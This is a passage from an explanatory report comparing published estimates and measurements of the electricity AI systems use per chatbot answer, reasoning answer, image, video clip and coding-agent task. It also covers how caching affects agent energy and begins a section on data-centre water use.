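The last column is rough because it counts the energy used to read the prompt as energy used to write the output. But de Vries's 2023 estimate per token is the same as Jegham and colleagues' and only about 40 per cent above Oviedo and colleagues'. At de Vries's rate, a 300-token answer would have used 0.43 Wh.

Oviedo and colleagues describe de Vries's figure as an estimate without batching, but its assumptions imply that requests were batched. Writing 2,000 tokens for each of 195 million requests a day would require about 1,250 tokens a second from each of the 3,617 servers. A server answering one person at a time with a 175-billion-parameter model could hardly come close to that rate. The estimate was too high mainly because it assumed responses of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and few people ask a chatbot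 for that much text.

The newer estimates differ more per token than per answer. Epoch AI's estimate of energy per token is less than half of Jegham and colleagues' for the same model, but the totals per answer are closer because Epoch AI assumed a longer answer.

### Checking the formula against measurements

Nobody can test the formula on GPT-4o, so Oviedo and colleagues compared it with measurements of open models. Most of these come from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), which runs models on H100 chips with the kind of software commercial services use and measures energy while the system is steadily busy. *From Prompts to Power* (Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2025) reports more than 32,500 measurements across 155 model designs.

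| Model and type of answer | Formula: server and building (Wh) | ML.ENERGY (Wh) | Caravaca and colleagues (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, standard | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, standard | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, standard | 0.06 | 0.11 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, long | 10.6 | 20.9 | – |

Oviedo and colleagues adjusted several of the measurements to match their assumed hardware and number format. They count a measurement as consistent if it falls within the middle half of their simulated answers, and all but one of these do. This test is easy to pass because the middle half spans a factor of about four, mostly due to how much answers vary in length.

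Most of the measurements cover only the chips, so under a stricter test they should be about half the formula's result, which also includes the rest of the server and the building. Both Llama models pass this test, but for Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1 the chips alone used nearly twice the formula's total. Longer answers explain part of the gap, since DeepSeek-R1 averaged 11,287 tokens per answer when measured. Still, the formula seems reliable only to within a factor of two or three, even for models whose design is public.

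### One request at a time

AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard, gives much higher figures for similar models. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) introduced it with 166 models, ten tasks and ratings from one to five stars, like the energy labels on appliances. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, every test runs on H100 chips and counts only the chips' energy. The benchmark sends a model one request at a time.

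The leaderboard lists Llama 3 70B at 1.72 Wh per query. Oviedo and colleagues treat this as a result for Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the same size, and divide it by 1.7 because the test stored the model's numbers in a less compact format. The result is 1.01 Wh, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 Wh in the two sets of measurements on busy systems. All three figures cover only the chips, so the gap of 20 to 25 times does not come from differences in the equipment counted. Most of it arises because the leaderboard test ran one query at a time, which left the chips underused, though the faster software in the other tests also contributes.

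Running every model under the same conditions is a sensible way to rank them, but multiplying the result by a chatbot's daily traffic is misleading. Oviedo and colleagues argue that estimates based on such conditions overstate commercial energy use by 4 to 20 times. They calculated that range by treating their own simulation as the true value, but the independent measurements for the 70-billion-parameter model also suggest that such estimates are too high.

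Companies can submit closed models to AI Energy Score through a secure testing environment, but the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were still missing from the leaderboard in the December 2025 update.

### What outsiders cannot check

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, point out that Oviedo and colleagues' approach needs new throughput data for each model because it doesn't take the model's design into account. The formula they propose instead predicts energy from design features such as the number of layers and the type of attention, and it came within 12 per cent on average across 13 open models. But the main obstacle remains, because companies keep those features secret for their commercial models. All 13 test models were also dense, meaning that every parameter is active for every token, and GPT-4o probably is not.

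Besides a model's design, outsiders do not know how many tokens per second a company's servers generate under real traffic, how long the answers are, or how much hidden reasoning comes before them. Services such as ChatGPT run several models, and users cannot always tell which one replied. The GPT-4o estimates from Epoch AI and from Jegham and colleagues are also out of date, since OpenAI released that model in May 2024.

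The agreement around 0.3 Wh is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates share many assumptions. All three recent ones assume H100-class servers and similar power figures, so an error in those assumptions would shift all three in the same direction. Oviedo and colleagues also cite the other two estimates, and Altman's number, as support for their own.

A company could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing, for each model, the electricity used to serve answers and the number of tokens the model generated, which Google left out of its paper.

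## Short answers, reasoning, images and video

The estimates near 0.3 Wh are all for short text answers. A chatbot may also spend minutes on a maths problem or produce a video clip, and each of these can count as one "query". Energy figures are comparable only if they are for the same unit of work.

How much more energy video takes than text depends on the length of the text. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, put a short AI-generated video at about 90 Wh, or 2,000 times the energy of generating text. Their text figure comes from an earlier study in which, according to Bahi's database, the models wrote only ten tokens per request. The same video takes about 265 times as much energy as an ordinary short answer, which uses 0.34 Wh.

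### Conversation and hard problems

Chung and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured the energy used by different kinds of work on the same equipment. They ran 46 open models on seven tasks: conversation, graduate-level science questions, code completion, questions about images, questions about videos, image generation and video generation. They tested 1,858 combinations of model, chip, number of chips and batch size, using Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips.

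For text, they measured energy while the accelerators were running a full batch, then divided it by the number of tokens generated. For images and videos, they divided the energy of a batch by the number of items in it. They counted only the accelerators' energy, which they put at 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's total.

An answer in ordinary conversation took 184 joules (0.05 Wh) on average, and an answer to a science question took 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh). For the science questions, the models first wrote out a long chain of reasoning, which users often do not see. These answers averaged 6,988 tokens, compared with 717 in conversation. Both energy figures are for each model's most efficient configuration on the B200.

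The two averages cover partly different models, so part of the 25-fold gap could come from the choice of models. Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, did both tasks on a single B200:

| Qwen 3 32B | Conversation | Science questions with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest batch size | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Average tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Energy per token (joules) | 0.151 | 0.312 | 2.1 |
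| Energy per answer (joules) | 95 | 2,192 | 23 |
| Energy per answer (Wh) | 0.026 | 0.61 | 23 |

Eleven times the tokens at 2.1 times the energy per token makes 23 times the energy per answer.

Each token took more energy in the long answers partly because their larger key-value caches left memory for only a quarter as many requests at once. When Chung and colleagues reduced the conversation batch to the same size, 128 requests, its energy per token rose by a factor of 1.4, to 0.209 joules. The long answers still used 1.5 times as much energy per token at equal batch sizes, because the chip has more stored results to read for each new token.

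Yang and Armour (2026) observed the same effect within single runs in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*. They let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens per answer. Each token near the end took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as one in the first 8,000. As the caches grew, the number of answers in progress fell to between 19 and 37 per cent of its starting level, but the chips still drew 78 to 94 per cent of their initial power.

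Longer answers do not always raise the energy per token. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that, on H100 and H200 chips, longer outputs could lower it by spreading a fixed amount of energy over more tokens. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, energy per token differed by less than 0.4 per cent between reasoning and ordinary mode. But those chips used about 17.5 joules per token, 56 times the figure for Qwen 3 32B, which suggests that they handled too few requests at once for longer answers to reduce the batch size. A busy commercial service is more likely to run short of memory, so the Michigan and Oxford results are probably a better guide to its energy use.

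### The same questions with reasoning on and off

The 23-fold difference for Qwen 3 32B reflects a change in both the mode and the questions, since people rarely ask graduate-level science questions in casual conversation. To isolate the effect of the mode, Yang and Armour tested models that can answer with or without reasoning. They compared 44 pairs of the two modes on the same hardware and the same seven sets of test questions, which covered subjects from mathematics to coding. Switching reasoning on multiplied the chips' energy use by about 3.7 on average.

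The effect was smaller in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, which reports energy for the whole server. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, reasoning raised the energy per problem from 178 to 313 kilojoules (50 to 87 Wh). On an easier set of mathematics problems, it added only 21 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the model still wrote nearly 6,000 tokens per AIME problem because it worked through the mathematics in its visible answer.

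Reasoning mode alone therefore seems to multiply energy use by roughly four or less in these tests, and much of the remaining gap between chat and problem solving comes from the questions. The factor of 3.7 is probably somewhat low because Yang and Armour cut off answers at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the test, and reasoning raised the share that hit the limit from 3 to 17 per cent. Letting four of the models write beyond 32,000 tokens increased their energy use by up to 6.1 times.

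Reasoning models also differ greatly in energy use. Those that solved more than 80 per cent of the AIME problems used between 1.5 and 50 Wh of chip energy per correct answer, depending on the model and hardware. These differences cannot be predicted from token counts alone. Two of Google's Gemma models wrote nearly the same number of tokens on the same chip, yet one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

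### Questions about images and videos

In three sizes of Qwen 3 model, Chung and colleagues found that each token of an answer about an image took 1.1 to 5.2 times as much chip energy as a token of ordinary conversation. For video, the range was 1.3 to 15 times.

Part of the extra energy goes into an encoder, which turns pixels into tokens, and the longer input takes up memory. With the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the chip had memory to spare, and batches stayed small because the server's CPU was slow to prepare the images and videos. The measurements exclude the CPU's electricity, so the full difference is probably larger. They also give energy per token, which cannot be used alone to work out the energy of a whole answer about a video, since its length may differ from that of a text conversation.

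### Generating an image or a video

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it in each of 20 to 50 denoising steps until a picture remains. Each step runs the whole picture through the model, so a small model that takes many steps can use more energy than a large one that takes few. Chung and colleagues found that energy use varied 20-fold between image models. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 50 steps, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion parameters and 28 steps.

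Video models work the same way but need much more energy because they process all the frames together. In the Michigan tests, a single video took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules (7 to 322 Wh), usually ten to a hundred times as much as an image. HunyuanVideo used the most energy because it generated 129 frames at 720p (720 by 1,280 pixels). CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, largely because its frames had 2.6 times as many pixels.

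Delavande and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, worked out how the energy grows, using the smallest Wan 2.1 model. It divides a clip into tokens, and their number is:

tokens = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

A clip of 81 frames at 720p comes to about 76,500 tokens. Because of attention, the work per step grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. Doubling the number of frames therefore takes about four times the energy, and doubling both height and width takes about 16 times. Halving the number of steps halves the energy. In tests on an H100 chip that varied each setting, the measured energy came within 12 per cent of the formula's predictions on average.

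They then ran seven open models at their default settings. Six of the results, which cover the chip, the ordinary processor and the memory, were:

| Model | Steps | Height × width (pixels) | Frames | Energy per clip (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 4 | 512 × 512 | 16 | 0.14 |
| LTX-Video | 40 | 512 × 704 | 121 | 3.7 |
| CogVideoX 5B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 49 | 25 |
| Mochi 1 | 64 | 480 × 848 | 84 | 52 |
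| Wan 2.1, 1.3B | 50 | 720 × 1280 | 81 | 90 |
| Wan 2.1, 14B | 50 | 720 × 1280 | 81 | 415 |

The formula predicts how one model's energy changes with its settings, but it cannot rank different models. LTX-Video made the clip with the most frames but used less than a hundredth of the energy of the larger Wan model.

The Michigan results fit the square rule fairly well. They imply that the larger Wan model uses about 80 Wh of chip energy per clip at 480 by 832 pixels, while Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh for the chip at 720p. A 720p frame has 2.3 times as many pixels, so the rule predicts 5.3 times as much energy if both clips had the same number of frames. The 720p figure is 4.5 times as high.

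### Commercial video services

The BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify paid for *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a study by the climate consultancy Carbon Trust. Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers for data and received no substantive response, so the figures for commercial video are also estimates by outsiders.

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, made one of the most recent estimates of the energy used to generate video. They started with the formula for the small Wan model, which predicts 366 Wh for an eight-second clip at 720p. They scaled the formula down because commercial services use faster software, matching it to a July 2026 estimate of 102 Wh for the same kind of clip from ByteDance's Seedance 1.5.

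Most clips that people generate are smaller than that. The same researchers collected 3.3 million public videos from OpenAI's Sora before the company closed the service in April 2026. About 76 per cent lasted five seconds, and 80 per cent were at the lower 480p resolution. For Sora's mix of lengths and resolutions, the formula gives an average of 24 Wh of chip energy per video. Adding idle chips, the rest of the server, cooling, storage and the training of video models brings the total to about 100 Wh. Training makes up about a third of that, so serving a video takes roughly 67 Wh.

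The 24 Wh figure depends heavily on the Seedance estimate, which is also calculated rather than measured, and on the assumption that customers of other services make the same kinds of clip as Sora users. But it is more realistic for an everyday clip than a figure for an open model running at 720p without commercial optimisations.

The energy used to make a film depends on both the number of clips generated and the energy of each one. According to its creators, Coca-Cola's one-minute holiday advertisement in 2025 took 70,000 generated clips, nearly all of which must have gone unused. One published estimate put the electricity at 70 megawatt-hours, or 1,000 Wh per clip. The total would be 6.3 megawatt-hours at the 90 Wh per clip that the Carbon Trust assumed.

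### Reference values

Bahi's TokWatt database gives a reference value for each unit of work, which is the median of the estimates he considered comparable, converted to his common boundary:

| Unit of work | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates used | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 | 5 |
| Image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 | 2 |
| Longer answer (about 1,000 tokens read and 1,000 written) | 2.3 | 0.97–3.2 | 3 | 1 |
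| Answer about a long document (about 10,000 tokens) | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 | 2 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 | 2 |

By these values, a reasoning answer uses 14 times as much energy as a short one and about four times as much as an image. A short video uses as much energy as 360 short answers, enough to run a 100-watt television for an hour and a quarter. A task given to a coding agent can use even more.

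The value for short answers has the broadest support. The Michigan average for conversation is about 0.09 Wh after multiplying by Bahi's factor of 1.72, which accounts for energy used by the rest of the server and the building. That is below the bottom of his range, probably because the Michigan chips were fully loaded and many of the models were small.

The reasoning value is less well supported than a count of ten estimates would imply, because nine of them use the batch size of eight that Jegham and colleagues assumed. The tenth is the 3.91 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for long answers. As an independent check, the Michigan average for reasoning comes to 2.2 Wh with the same adjustment, about half of Bahi's value but well within his range.

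The lowest and highest figures for images and videos come partly from an MIT Technology Review investigation. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of the research, cites the investigation's figures of 1,141 joules for an image and 3.4 megajoules for a five-second video, and describes both as chip energy. According to Bahi's database, the video figure has already been doubled to account for the rest of the server. If this is right, anyone who relies on the review's description and doubles the figure again will get twice the correct amount.

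Bahi's video value is the median of three estimates, so it rests on a single measurement. Under his selection rules, that is probably the one the Hugging Face researchers made of the larger Wan 2.1 model in July 2025. Their later paper gives 415 Wh for this model at 720p, or about 470 Wh with building overhead. Using that result would nearly quadruple the reference value.

A more precise unit would avoid some of this confusion. The Carbon Trust tried dividing a video's emissions by its pixels and frames, but the result still rose with resolution because energy grows faster than the number of pixels. It recommends reporting the impact per video at stated settings, such as 5.4 seconds at 720p with 15 frames per second and 50 denoising steps.

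## Coding agents and other long tasks

A coding agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. A user gives it a job, such as fixing a bug, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer, so one instruction can lead to dozens of calls.

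A coding agent sends the model the whole conversation so far with every call. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with nearly 20,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions. If each step adds another 1,000 tokens, the conversation is about 70,000 tokens long at the 50th step, but the model has received 2.2 million tokens over all the calls. After 100 steps it has received 7 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly triples the total.

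The service keeps the key-value cache from one call to the next, so it runs prefill only on the new text and reuses the stored results for the rest. This reuse is called a cached-context read, and it still takes energy. To write each new token, the model looks up the stored results for every earlier token, so the work grows with the length of the context multiplied by the length of the reply. A 400-token reply takes about 280,000 of these look-ups after a 500-token question and about 60 million in a 150,000-token conversation.

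### Where the tokens go

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed the logs of one engineer who used Claude Code on six projects between June and August 2026. The logs cover ten weeks, 42 sessions and 752 tasks. A task here means one request from the engineer and all the model calls that followed it. Anthropic's service counted 0.99 billion tokens:

| Kind of token | Millions | Share |
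|---|---|---|
| Cached-context reads | 940.5 | 94.8% |
| Cache writes (new text, processed and then stored) | 48.3 | 4.9% |
| Output | 3.6 | 0.4% |
| Other new input | 0.2 | 0.02% |

The total counts text again each time a call re-reads it. The model read 260 tokens from the cache for each token it wrote.

Most of that context came from earlier work in the same session. Cached reads per call grew 5.3-fold over a session, from about 70,000 tokens to 372,000, but only 1.4-fold within a task. The agent therefore reads far more to answer a simple question late in a long session than to answer the same question at the start. When the engineer only wanted something explained, the agent used no tools in 73 per cent of cases, but the median request of this kind still used 182,000 tokens.

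One engineer's habits may be unusual, but a larger experiment found a similar pattern. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models as coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, 500 real bugs in open-source software with tests that check each fix. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and input tokens accounted for most of the difference. In the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reads made up most of the tokens and most of the cost at every stage, from exploring the code to checking the fix.

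Token use was hard to predict. Each model attempted every task four times, and its most expensive attempt typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, though in extreme cases the difference was 30-fold. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models also underestimated their own token use when asked to predict it. Bai and colleagues counted tokens and dollars, not energy, so their finding about the bill partly reflects Anthropic's prices.

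Token counts taken from an agent's logs can easily be wrong. Claude Code writes a separate record for each block of a reply, and every record repeats the token counts for the whole reply, so adding up the records would have doubled the engineer's total. The main log also includes only the last call made by each subagent, a separate copy of the assistant that handles part of a job. The calls it omitted contained nine-tenths of the subagents' tokens. Including them raised the energy estimate by only about 5 per cent, because most of those calls ran on a small model.

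### Three ways of charging for cached text

Nobody outside Anthropic can measure the electricity used to process these tokens, so Vartziotis and colleagues estimated it. They began with EcoLogits, an open-source calculator that estimates the energy use of commercial models from the length of the output and the time the server spends on the reply, without counting the input.

For comparison, they adapted an earlier model of their own that adds up the calculations and memory traffic inside a chip. They ran it with three assumptions about cached tokens. In the first, cached tokens are free. In the second, they skip prefill, but the chip reads their stored results from memory for every token it writes. In the third, a cached token costs as much as new text. The table gives the results for a typical call, with 153,355 cached tokens, 804 new ones and 389 output tokens, and for all ten weeks:

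| Method | Charge for cached tokens | Typical call (Wh) | Ten weeks (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits | None | 0.71 | 9.9 |
| Chip model | None | 0.66 | 36.8 |
| Chip model | Memory reads for each output token | 11.5 | 248 |
| Chip model | Same as new text | 30.1 | 456 |

The second assumption matches how caching works, so Vartziotis and colleagues use 248 kWh as their main estimate. This is 25 times the EcoLogits figure, or about 330 Wh per task compared with 13 Wh.

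Neither method has been checked against metered energy for long cached contexts, so it is unclear which of the two estimates, which differ 25-fold, is more accurate. The chip model came within 5 to 27 per cent of measurements on open models, but those requests had 500 input tokens, 500 output tokens and no caching, whereas reading the cache accounts for about 90 per cent of its estimate here. The estimate also depends on the size of Anthropic's models, which the company does not publish, and plausible sizes give results from 105 to 585 kWh.

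Vartziotis and colleagues tested part of the chip model by timing three open models as the context grew, and found that the time per output token rose almost linearly. At about 93,000 tokens, re-reading the context took 68 per cent of the time for each new token in Llama 3.3 70B and 45 per cent in the smaller gpt-oss-20b. At 1,000 tokens, it took 1 to 3 per cent. EcoLogits does not account for this re-reading.

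The chip model probably overstates that energy use. A fully loaded H100 chip uses about 26 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit it streams from memory, while the model's figure is up to six times as high. Using 26 picojoules instead would lower the bottom of the range from 105 to 33 kWh, or by only 7 per cent if part of the difference accounts for additional memory traffic. Vartziotis and colleagues conclude that their figures lie at or towards the high end of what is plausible.

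### Estimates based on prices

Couch, a software developer, made a simpler estimate in January 2026, using prices to work out how energy divides between kinds of token. He started from Epoch AI's estimate that a 100,000-token input with a reply of about 530 tokens uses 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for a new input token, and he assumed that energy follows the same ratio:

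energy per million new input tokens = 40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) ≈ 390 Wh

Output tokens then use five times as much energy as input tokens, or 1,950 Wh per million. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for cache reads and a quarter more than the input price for cache writes, so scaling energy with price gives 39 Wh per million tokens for reads and about 490 Wh for writes.

With these factors, Couch estimates that his median Claude Code session used 41 Wh over 24 calls. His median working day, with two or three agents running at once, used 1,300 Wh. He calls the estimate "napkin math" and notes that prices reflect business strategy as well as cost.

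The same factors can be applied to the engineer's ten weeks. Charging cache writes as new input gives:

- Cached reads: 940.5 million × 39 Wh per million = 36.7 kWh
- New text: 48.5 million × 390 Wh per million = 18.9 kWh
- Output: 3.62 million × 1,950 Wh per million = 7.1 kWh

The total is about 63 kWh, or 67 kWh with the higher rate for cache writes. Three methods applied to essentially the same tokens give about 10 kWh (EcoLogits), 63 kWh (Couch's factors) and 250 kWh (the chip model). The difference comes mainly from cached reads, which account for none of the first total, 59 per cent of the second and about 90 per cent of the third.

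In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published on The Climate Brink in August 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a similar estimate for eight weeks of his own work. His 1,138 prompts to Claude Code led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96 per cent of them cached reads. He estimated that this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt. His range of 60 to 290 Wh per prompt came from using three published sets of energy factors, including Couch's, and assuming that cached reads use between 1 and 25 per cent as much energy as new text.

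Some reports got the unit wrong. Fast Company Middle East gave the figure as 150 kilowatt-hours per prompt, a thousand times too high. At that rate, eight weeks of prompts would have used 170,000 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an average American home uses in 16 years.

Hausfather's three sets of factors have a lot in common, though he describes them as independent. Two of them rely on prices, and his central estimate counts cached reads at about a tenth of the rate for new text throughout. The chip model's rate of about 250 Wh per million tokens would put his eight weeks at roughly 800 kWh, well above the 330 kWh at the top of his range. The EcoLogits rate for the engineer's work would give about 32 kWh, below the bottom of his range.

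### What measurements of open models show

Researchers can meter the energy of agents that run on open models. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, recorded the tokens and chip energy of each call while several agent systems worked through SWE-bench Verified. They then fitted a formula that gives each kind of token its own energy cost. Converted to the units Couch used, the results on an Nvidia B200 chip were:

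| Wh per million tokens | New input | Cached reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch's factors (assumed) | 390 | 39 | 1,950 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters (measured) | 9.4 | 0.57 | 976 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters, 3 billion active (measured) | 1.8 | 0.15 | 183 |

A cached token was measured to use 6 to 8 per cent as much energy as a new one, so Couch's figure of a tenth, which he took from Anthropic's prices, is close. His figure for new input is doubtful because it is about 40 times the measurement for the larger of these two models, while his output figure is only twice the measurement. He based the input figure on the 40 Wh estimate, which also looks too high compared with earlier measurements of prefill.

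With the factors measured for the 27-billion-parameter model, the engineer's ten weeks would have taken about 4.5 kWh of chip energy, 78 per cent of it for writing output. Multiplying by Bahi's factor of 1.72 to include the rest of the server and the building gives about 8 kWh, close to the EcoLogits total. The result suggests that an agent uses most of its energy to write output rather than to re-read.

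The figure for Claude is likely to be higher. Anthropic's models are probably larger. Most of the tests by Cho and colleagues used contexts of at most 64,000 tokens, while the engineer's typical call had more than 150,000. Their formula also has no term for context length multiplied by output length, so it counts some of the energy used for re-reading as energy used for output. Re-reading also takes a larger share of the energy on a busy service, because batching does not spread the energy used for re-reading over many requests.

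Even so, 248 kWh looks too high. In the measurements, each output token took about 3.5 joules, including any re-reading. For the typical call, the chip model gives about 34 joules per output token for re-reading alone, even at the smallest size assumed for Claude Sonnet. A longer context and a larger model could explain much of that tenfold difference, but probably not all of it. A few tens of kilowatt-hours for the ten weeks seems more likely than 248, though nobody has measured a model of Claude's size with contexts this long.

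Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* that the energy saved by caching depends heavily on context length. They ran a 30-billion-parameter model on a small machine, one request at a time. A call that reused the cache took 54 per cent as much energy as an uncached one at 4,000 input tokens, and 10 per cent as much near 32,000. In a separate test, agents recovered from a failed step in conversations of up to 7,333 tokens. Keeping the cache cut the new text they had to process by 86 per cent, but saved only 8 per cent of the energy used in recovery. The rest of the energy went mostly into writing replies, running tools and waiting.

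Measurements of whole tasks differ even more than the estimates. Cho and colleagues measured about 57 kilojoules (16 Wh) per SWE-bench Verified task for a single agent using the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh) for an agent using a later Qwen model of the same size. The second agent wrote about three times as much text per task and used 16 times as much energy per output token.

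Most of that second difference probably comes from what each measurement included and from idle time. Cho and colleagues counted only the energy the chip used above its idle level. The 830 Wh figure covers a whole server, which worked on one task at a time and drew an average of 1,406 watts for about 35 minutes per task. Its two accelerators dropped from about 800 watts to 150 while the agent ran tests or searched files, but the rest of the server kept drawing power. A commercial service would use those gaps to answer other people's requests, so 830 Wh is a better estimate for a developer with a private server than for a Claude Code user.

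### Shortening the context

Starting a new session for each task should save energy because the agent has less to re-read. Vartziotis and colleagues recalculated the ten weeks as if each task had begun this way. Cached reads fell by 76 per cent, and the energy estimate fell from 248 to 97 kWh. The EcoLogits estimate did not change because it does not account for context. The 151 kWh saving is an upper limit because a new session loses information the agent may need, and finding it again takes extra calls.

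Deleting old text in the middle of a task can increase energy use. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Physical Cost of Context*, tested an agent that kept its five most recent tool results and replaced older ones with short placeholders. It sent a third fewer input tokens, but its estimated chip energy rose from 1.96 to 4.41 kilojoules per task. A service can reuse stored computations only up to the first changed token and must reprocess everything after it, so the amount of newly processed text rose sevenfold.

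Cho and colleagues tried the same technique with two agent systems and two models, and energy use rose in all four combinations. Whether a shorter context saves energy therefore depends on when the software removes the text. The safest time is between unrelated tasks, when the agent is least likely to need the old text.

### What would settle the figure

Bahi's TokWatt database gives 150 Wh (range 60 to 290 Wh) for a task delegated to a coding agent, 321 Wh for a session and 2,150 Wh for a developer's working day. The task value comes from Hausfather alone. The session value is the midpoint between Couch's 41 Wh and Hausfather's 600 Wh, so it describes neither person's use. Bahi calls the agent values the least certain in the database.

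The range for a task is too narrow. Three methods applied to the engineer's logs give about 13, 83 and 330 Wh per task, and two of those estimates fall outside it. Even 13 Wh is as much energy as nearly 40 short chatbot answers use, which fits Oviedo and colleagues' expectation that agentic queries use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones. It is uncertain whether the multiple is in the tens or the hundreds.

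For agents, a provider would have to publish a model's electricity use along with separate counts of new input, cache write, cached read and output tokens. A single electricity total would not show how the energy divides among them. Figures for several workloads with different mixes would let outsiders estimate the energy used per token of each kind, as Cho and colleagues did for open models.

The provider would also need to report energy per output token at several context lengths, such as 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, under normal traffic. Without these figures, outsiders could not tell how the energy used for re-reading grows over a long session. The figures should include the energy used to store caches between calls, which the ten-week estimates leave out. Anthropic has published no energy figures per prompt or per token, according to Hausfather, and Bahi found no provider that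 had published measurements for a leading commercial agent.

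## Water use, carbon emissions and hardware manufacture

Researchers estimate water use and carbon emissions by multiplying electricity use by a factor, such as the litres of water used or grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. The factor depends on where the data centre is, which power plants supply it, and whether the count includes making the hardware. It can affect the estimate as much as the energy figure does. The 0.24 Wh of electricity used for Google's median prompt is counted as either 0.02 or 0.08 g of carbon dioxide, depending on which of two standard accounting methods a company uses.

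### Cooling water and power-plant water

Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove heat from servers. In a typical cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of outside air. Some of it evaporates and carries heat away, and pumps return the rest to the building. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain part of the remaining water and top up the system.

Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes from a river, an aquifer or a public supply. Consumption is the part the facility does not return, mostly because the water has evaporated. Google consumes about 80 per cent of the water its data centres withdraw, according to Elsworth and colleagues. Power plants also use water for cooling but return most of it. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) puts the American average at 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour generated.

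The usual measure of on-site water use is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water a data centre uses for each kilowatt-hour that reaches its computers. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, warns that "uses" has several meanings here. The international standard for WUE has three categories: the first counts all the water that enters the site, the second subtracts water that leaves it for certain kinds of reuse, and the third adds power-plant water. Consumption per answer, for cooling and power plants together, is roughly:

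water = server energy × WUE + server energy × PUE × litres consumed per kWh generated

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) varies widely between operators. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled 2024 figures, some of them estimates, for twelve large operators in the United States. The figures ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour.

Companies often describe new data centres as "closed-loop", meaning that the loop that cools the chips reuses the same water. Masanet calculates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt site takes only as much water as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. But the building must still release the heat outdoors, and may do so by evaporating water. Han and colleagues describe one closed-loop site with a reserved supply of 8 million gallons (30 million litres) a day for the hottest days.

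Dry coolers, which blow outside air over sealed pipes, avoid evaporation but need more electricity. One company told officials that evaporative cooling would cut electricity demand at its Louisiana sites by 25 to 35 per cent during summer peaks. This trade-off may shrink, because AI chips can run on warm coolant. Masanet estimates that with coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller in air as hot as 40°C.

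### The bottle of water

The best-known claim about AI and water is that a few chatbot answers use a 500 mL bottle of water. It comes from an estimate by Li and colleagues that GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of the model behind the first ChatGPT, consumed that much for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers.

They started from OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh to write 100 pages, and assumed 4 Wh of server energy for an answer of 150 to 300 words. Microsoft, which hosted the model, had published a WUE of 0.55 and a PUE of 1.17 for its American data centres. That gives:

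- Cooling: 4 Wh × 0.55 litres per kWh = 2.2 mL
- Power plants: 4 Wh × 1.17 × 3.14 litres per kWh = 14.7 mL

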